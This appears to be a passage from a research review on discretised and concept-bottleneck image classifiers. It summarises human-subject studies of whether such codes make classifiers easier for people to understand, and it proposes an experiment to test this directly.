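Discreteness itself seems to lower the accuracy of image classifiers only a little. The clearest evidence is the ConvNeXt-Tiny test, in which the codes were the only change, although it covers one network and one dataset. Having too few active codes can lower accuracy much more, but retraining recovers a large part of the loss in image classifiers, and activating more codes did the same in Tamkin and colleagues' language models. The results for birds may not carry over to language models, which choose among tens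 of thousands of tokens instead of 200 species.

In models with named concepts, accuracy can depend most on which concepts are chosen. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the yes-or-no concepts that people had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas widely used concept models score above 70 per cent. The 37.5 per cent figure isn't a strict limit, because only one person annotated each image and the annotations contain errors. Continuous scores may also capture real differences that yes-or-no labels leave out.

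Much of the difference, however, seems to come from information in the image that the concepts don't describe. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network so that each concept score depended on a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. The patch-based scores were still continuous, so rounding can't explain this drop. The unrestricted network had apparently used the rest of the bird, or the background, to score concepts such as beak shape.

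Most concept models for CUB train on labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, and each species has its own combination of labels. A network can therefore recognise the species first and then fill in the matching labels, including those for concepts that aren't visible in the photograph. Hard concepts, which pass on only yes or no, don't necessarily prevent this, and such a model could use them and still lose little accuracy.

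The number of named concepts seems to matter less for accuracy than the information they convey. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 72.09 per cent accuracy on CUB with 16 concepts and 73.75 per cent with 112. The researchers trained the concept predictor before the class predictor and say this rules out leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage with the same training order. High accuracy with a short list therefore doesn't show that the model found each concept in the photograph.

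## Whether people understand discretised classifiers better

Experiments have not yet shown that people understand a classifier better when it uses discrete codes. People work faster with fewer concepts and tend to like short explanations, but in the studies that also tested how accurately people predicted what the system would do, shorter explanations hardly changed their accuracy. Most of the evidence is also indirect, because participants saw rules, maps or highlighted pictures rather than the codes of a discretised classifier.

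### Preference, speed, workload and prediction

Preference is which explanation people like better. Speed is how long they take to complete a task with it. Workload is the mental effort the task takes, which researchers often measure with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six questions. In a prediction task, people see a new input and say what the classifier will output. This comes closest to what most of us mean by understanding a classifier.

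These measures can give different results. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 experiment in which very detailed explanations from medical software made people trust it more but also rely on it too much. Many studies instead measure whether people recognise what a feature stands for. Someone could recognise every code in a bird classifier and still not know which of them would make it mistake a finch for a sparrow. When language models score the descriptions of features, as they did in Quirke and colleagues' tests, the scores do not measure any person's understanding.

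Tests of how well people predict a classifier's output also need a baseline without explanations. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, anyone who can recognise a canoe will usually predict its output for a picture of one, with or without an explanation.

### Coarse maps and mental effort

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations with more bits take more effort to use. They explained reward functions, which give each situation a score that an autonomous agent tries to maximise. In their main experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. The explanation was a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. A region works much like a code, because the reader can't tell the squares inside it apart.

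They measured complexity in bits, as in the information bottleneck, and distortion as the mean squared error in predicting rewards from regions. More complex maps usually have less distortion, which would make the two effects hard to separate, so they added maps that grouped the squares by row or column regardless of their rewards. These maps had more distortion at the same complexity.

Participants ranked a set of items by reward. The score for this task, called feature ranking, is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the rankings share two comparisons out of four, for a score of 0.5. Participants also drew the path through the grid that they thought would collect the most reward. The score for a path is

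$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{person}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the best path earns 4, the worst −2 and the participant's path 1, the score is again 0.5.

After exclusions, 45 people remained in the grid experiment. Each saw one grid with random rewards and one in which the reward fell steadily with distance from a particular square. A further 45 did a similar task with colours, where the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. The table gives rank correlations:

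| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Distance grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues analysed each reward function separately, the link between complexity and workload was significant only in the random grid. Once they allowed for differences between individuals, it was significant for the two grids combined and for the two colour tasks combined. They suspect that the path scores failed in the colour task partly because some people found the best path by luck. The colour maps also weren't drawn on the grid where people planned their path, so they had to translate from one to the other.

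The strong correlations for ranking partly follow from the task's design. If a map puts two squares in the same region, it doesn't indicate which is worth more, so nobody could rank them reliably. The result does show that people use that information when the map contains it.

This experiment did not involve a classifier, which is an important difference. Its map of 25 squares covers every possible input, while an explanation of a bird classifier has to help people with photographs that neither they nor the classifier have seen before.

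### Inferring a classifier's output from 8, 16 or 32 concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied an ordinary network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms. Its explanations gave each class a weight for every concept on a list. For "bedroom", a bed might add 4.2 and a sofa subtract 1.3. The length of this list is analogous to the codebook size K, although the network was continuous and stayed the same throughout.

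The 125 participants, recruited online, each received explanations with either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or 10 example images per class. Each person saw 10 photographs. In the concept groups, participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface added up the weights for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Output inferred correctly | Median time per photograph |
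|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the three concept groups, accuracy is how often the network predicted the class with the highest total, calculated from the concepts people ticked. It doesn't include people's own guesses. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

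The advantage over example images is at most 4.8 points, while the standard deviation between participants was 22 to 30 points. With about 30 people per group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Quadrupling the number of concepts made the task take more than two and a half times as long without improving the result.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the network's class the highest total. A person who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 per cent, so the third they got wrong came from mistakes in recognising concepts. People spent 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8 and 1.4 seconds when there were 32, so they may have looked less carefully when there were more. A classifier with built-in codes could avoid these mistakes by listing its active codes. Readers would still have to know what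 the codes meant, which this experiment didn't test because all the concepts had ordinary names.

Afterwards, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, using a bar chart that showed how many of the network's predictions each one explained correctly. Of these options, 28 per cent chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on these preferences, although recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8. They note that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than the general public.

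### When a new concept gets a name

Lage and colleagues asked whether it helps to give a recurring combination its own name, a question that bears more directly on codebook size. Their explanations were lists of rules about which food or medicine suited an imaginary alien, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien who is calm on a rainy day wants dairy products or vegetables.

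They tested explanations of 2, 5 or 10 lines. In a separate experiment, they introduced one, three or five new concepts, each defined as a combination of conditions. Half the explanations defined each concept on its own line and then used its name in the rules, while the other half spelled out the conditions wherever they were needed. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used "windy" as a name for an alien who was checking the news or coughing. It compares naming a concept to naming the nodes of a neural network. Naming a concept is also much like adding a code to a codebook, since it shortens the rules but gives the reader another definition to learn.

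Participants answered three kinds of question. They predicted the recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether a change in one condition would alter whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks. The table shows the effects on response time for correct answers, with the range across the food and medicine versions:

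| Change to the explanation | Extra time per question | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 s | One version |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6–2.4 s | One version |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 s | Both versions |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9–13.0 s | Both versions |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9–1.9 s | Neither version |

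People therefore took 8 or 9 seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2, about the same increase as from adding one or two new concepts. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time, but found the opposite. They suggest that the extra lines of definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so the added difficulty probably made them slower instead. They rated explanations with more lines or more new concepts as harder to use. They also found spelled-out concepts easier than named ones, though this difference was significant in only one version.

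These results seem to favour small codebooks, but they may not apply to someone who reads many explanations with the same codebook. Every question described a different alien with new definitions, so participants could not learn a name and use it again. The names also had no natural connection to their definitions, whereas Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Codes for recognisable concepts, such as "goldfinch", may therefore be worth having even if codes for combinations such as "news or coughing" are not.

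People were less accurate on questions about a changed condition than on predictions, and in the experiment on length they took 14 to 21 seconds longer. One of the main arguments for discrete codes is that we can swap one and see what happens. A computer can do this easily, but people who had to work out the effect of a change from written rules found it the hardest of the three tasks.

### Pictures drawn from codes

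Two studies showed people images made from quantised features. Freytag, Rühle and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing through bag-of-visual-word glasses*, used a type of image classifier common before deep networks. It cuts a photograph into overlapping patches, describes the edges in each patch, and replaces each description with the nearest code. It then classifies the photograph by how often each code occurs, without using the codes' positions.

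To show people what quantisation removes, the researchers replaced each patch of an image with the most probable patch for its code. They made these pictures with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 codes, and made others from the edge descriptions without any codes. Twenty people, mostly the researchers' colleagues, sorted the pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as streets and highways. They had no time limit and could look at example photographs throughout.

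People recognised more scenes as K increased. Freytag and colleagues present the accuracies only in a graph, which shows that people did significantly worse than the classifier at K = 32. The gap narrowed with larger codebooks, but it remained at K = 2,048 and even when the pictures came from unquantised descriptions. People did at least as well as the classifier only when they saw the original photographs. The classifier otherwise did better, even though the pictures showed people where each patch belonged and the classifier didn't have that information.

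Freytag and colleagues conclude that people need thousands of codes to understand an image, which seems to conflict with Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32 concepts, but the tasks were very different. People can take in hundreds of patches at a glance when they form a picture, but they have to check a list of concepts one by one. Freytag and colleagues' participants also named the scene rather than the classifier's output. With 2,048 codes, someone might easily recognise a street without knowing why the classifier labelled it a highway.

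In *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023) fitted codebooks to neural classifiers that were already trained. Their method, PIQ, reserves an equal share of the codes for each class. When the classifier predicts "canoe", PIQ replaces the classifier's internal vectors with the nearest "canoe" codes. A decoder then turns these codes into a mask that highlights part of the image, and people see the highlighted image but not the codes.

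Participants rated the explanations from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Most of the images were mixtures, such as two digits on top of each other, so that a good explanation had to pick out the one that the classifier had recognised. The table compares PIQ with the best-rated of the other methods people saw:

| Images | Participants | PIQ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (first set) | 23 | 4.04 | 2.40 |
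| Two items of clothing | 16 | 4.87 | 3.18 |
| Digit over clothing | 22 | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Two drawings, equally strong | 20 | 2.60 | 2.35 |
| Two drawings, one stronger | 20 | 3.55 | 3.00 |
| Photographs | 23 | 3.63 | 2.53 |

For the photographs, the other method was GradCAM, which highlights regions that influenced the prediction. Paissan and colleagues also asked people to name the class from the explanation alone. Although people clearly preferred PIQ, they were right 86.1 per cent of the time with it and 88.0 per cent with GradCAM. The researchers point out that PIQ removes more of the background, which leaves fewer clues. The task also doesn't test whether people understand the classifier, since they can name the class just by recognising an object such as a canoe.

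The codes may not have been responsible for the high ratings. For photographs, the researchers trained the decoder on object outlines from a separate segmentation model, and participants may have just liked the clean outlines. They weren't shown a version of PIQ without quantisation, which would have shown how much the codes contributed.

### Newer tests of prediction and recognition

In *VisionLogic*, the largest recent study of prediction, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned some of the features of trained image classifiers into on/off statements. For each image, they found the few features, typically between one and seven, that were enough to reproduce the prediction. They then set a threshold for each feature and class at the lowest value at which that feature had been selected, or the highest value for negative activations. To find out what in the image a feature responded to, they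 blurred regions until the statement switched from true to false.

In the evaluation, 465 people first saw images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and tried to work out its rules. They then predicted its output for new images. VisionLogic's explanations led to better predictions than two earlier methods, ACE and CRAFT, in all three tasks. The difference was significant for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, but not for two species of fox.

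This is the right kind of test, but it compared VisionLogic with other explanation methods. ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts, is a weak comparison. Participants who saw ACE explanations scored 1.01 on huskies and wolves, 0.96 on otters and beavers and about 0.93 on foxes, relative to a baseline group who apparently saw no explanations. An explanation could therefore beat ACE and still help very little. The classifiers also kept computing with continuous values, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the on/off statements determined the prediction. It also didn't include a version of VisionLogic without thresholds.

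In *InfoDisent*, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) tested explanations that use only the strongest responses of continuous features. Participants saw an image with explanations for its two most likely classes, and chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The 60 participants per dataset were right 59.3 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 64.7 per cent on birds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In earlier studies of birds with other participants, accuracy ranged from 51.5 per cent for ProtoPNet to 67.9 per cent for LucidPPN. The choice of method can therefore change participants' accuracy by more than 16 points even without discrete codes, and any comparison of codebooks would have to separate this large effect from that of the codes.

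In a second test, people judged whether the network was right. On birds, they scored 0.81 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to spot its mistakes. An explanation may therefore help people predict a classifier's output but still leave them too willing to believe it.

Studies can also find large differences in trust without testing how well people predict a model's output. Panousis and Marcos asked people to rate their belief in a model's prediction from −2 (almost certainly wrong) to 2 (almost certainly right). The average was 0.79 for models with trained concept predictors and −0.03 for those that took their concept scores from CLIP.

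Other recent studies test whether people recognise concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a concept highlighted in one image to five candidate concepts. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people pick out the image that didn't belong and name the concept the others shared. Both tasks are sensible tests of whether a code means anything to people, but they don't test whether people know how the classifier uses it.

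*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same model with and without a restriction. Participants rated descriptions of an image from a dense model, a sparse model and a sparse model whose features had been separated more cleanly. However, the models differed in sparsity rather than discretisation, and participants judged how well the descriptions fitted the image rather than what a classifier would do with it.

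### The missing comparison

Some researchers assume that on/off values are easier for people to understand. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) write that people can reason more easily about whether a bed is present than about a 0.74 probability of a bed. They build this assumption into their measure of understandability but don't test it on people. Their explanation of an indoor/outdoor classifier was less accurate when it used people's yes-or-no labels. Its outputs differed from the classifier's by 4.20 on average, compared with 0.93 when it used continuous concept values.

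None of these studies compares people's understanding of the same classifier with and without discretisation. Freytag and colleagues varied K and included an unquantised version, but asked people about the scene. Peng and colleagues asked people to choose an encoder rather than predict how one would behave. In the word-cloud study in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, people did guess a model's predictions, but the comparison was between learned codes and clusters, which are both discrete.

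To test directly whether discrete codes help people understand a classifier, researchers could train four versions of one bird classifier on the same photographs, one with continuous features and the others with 16, 64 and 512 codes. The three discrete versions should have the same number of active codes, so that any difference between them comes from codebook size. All four should be about equally accurate, because a classifier that makes more mistakes may be harder to predict for that reason alone. If the small codebook lowers accuracy, the researchers could use a smaller continuous network or leave out species that the codes can't separate.

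The codes must also determine the prediction. Saralajew and colleagues checked this by predicting each class from the nearest matching combination of yes-or-no concepts and comparing the result with the classifier's own output. In their most restricted network, this rule was right 45.05 per cent of the time. The network itself was more accurate, so its decisions depended on something beyond the listed concepts. People reading its explanations could therefore make wrong predictions even if they understood every concept.

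Each participant would study one version of the classifier, with its predictions and explanations for a few dozen photographs, and then predict its output for new ones. Each question would offer the true species and the classifier's most likely alternative. The new photographs should include many that the classifier gets wrong. A birdwatcher who ignored the explanations and always chose the true species would score 90 per cent if the classifier were right on 90 per cent of the photographs, but only 50 per cent if it were wrong on half of them.

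Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would see the predictions without explanations. The other would study the continuous classifier with the features in its explanations rounded to on or off. If this second group did as well as the people with codes, the benefit would come from the simpler display, and there would be no need to discretise the classifier. The researchers should record time, workload and preference separately, and ask participants what would happen if one code replaced another.

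The experiment would need roughly 100 people in each of the six groups, or about 600 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups. This assumes that scores would vary between people as much as they did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2022 study, where the standard deviation was about 25 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take four times as many people. Giving each person more photographs would reduce these numbers somewhat, because a score based on only 10 answers varies a lot by chance.

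The three views predict different results. If codes make explanations exact, people should do better with codes than with continuous features, especially when judging the effect of a swap. If discretisation hides information, they should do well when a single code decides the class but badly when the decision depends on a combination of codes or on a code that is active almost everywhere. If the number of codes should fit the task, the best K should be smaller for telling water birds from land birds than for telling one sparrow species from another, so the experiment would need to include both tasks.
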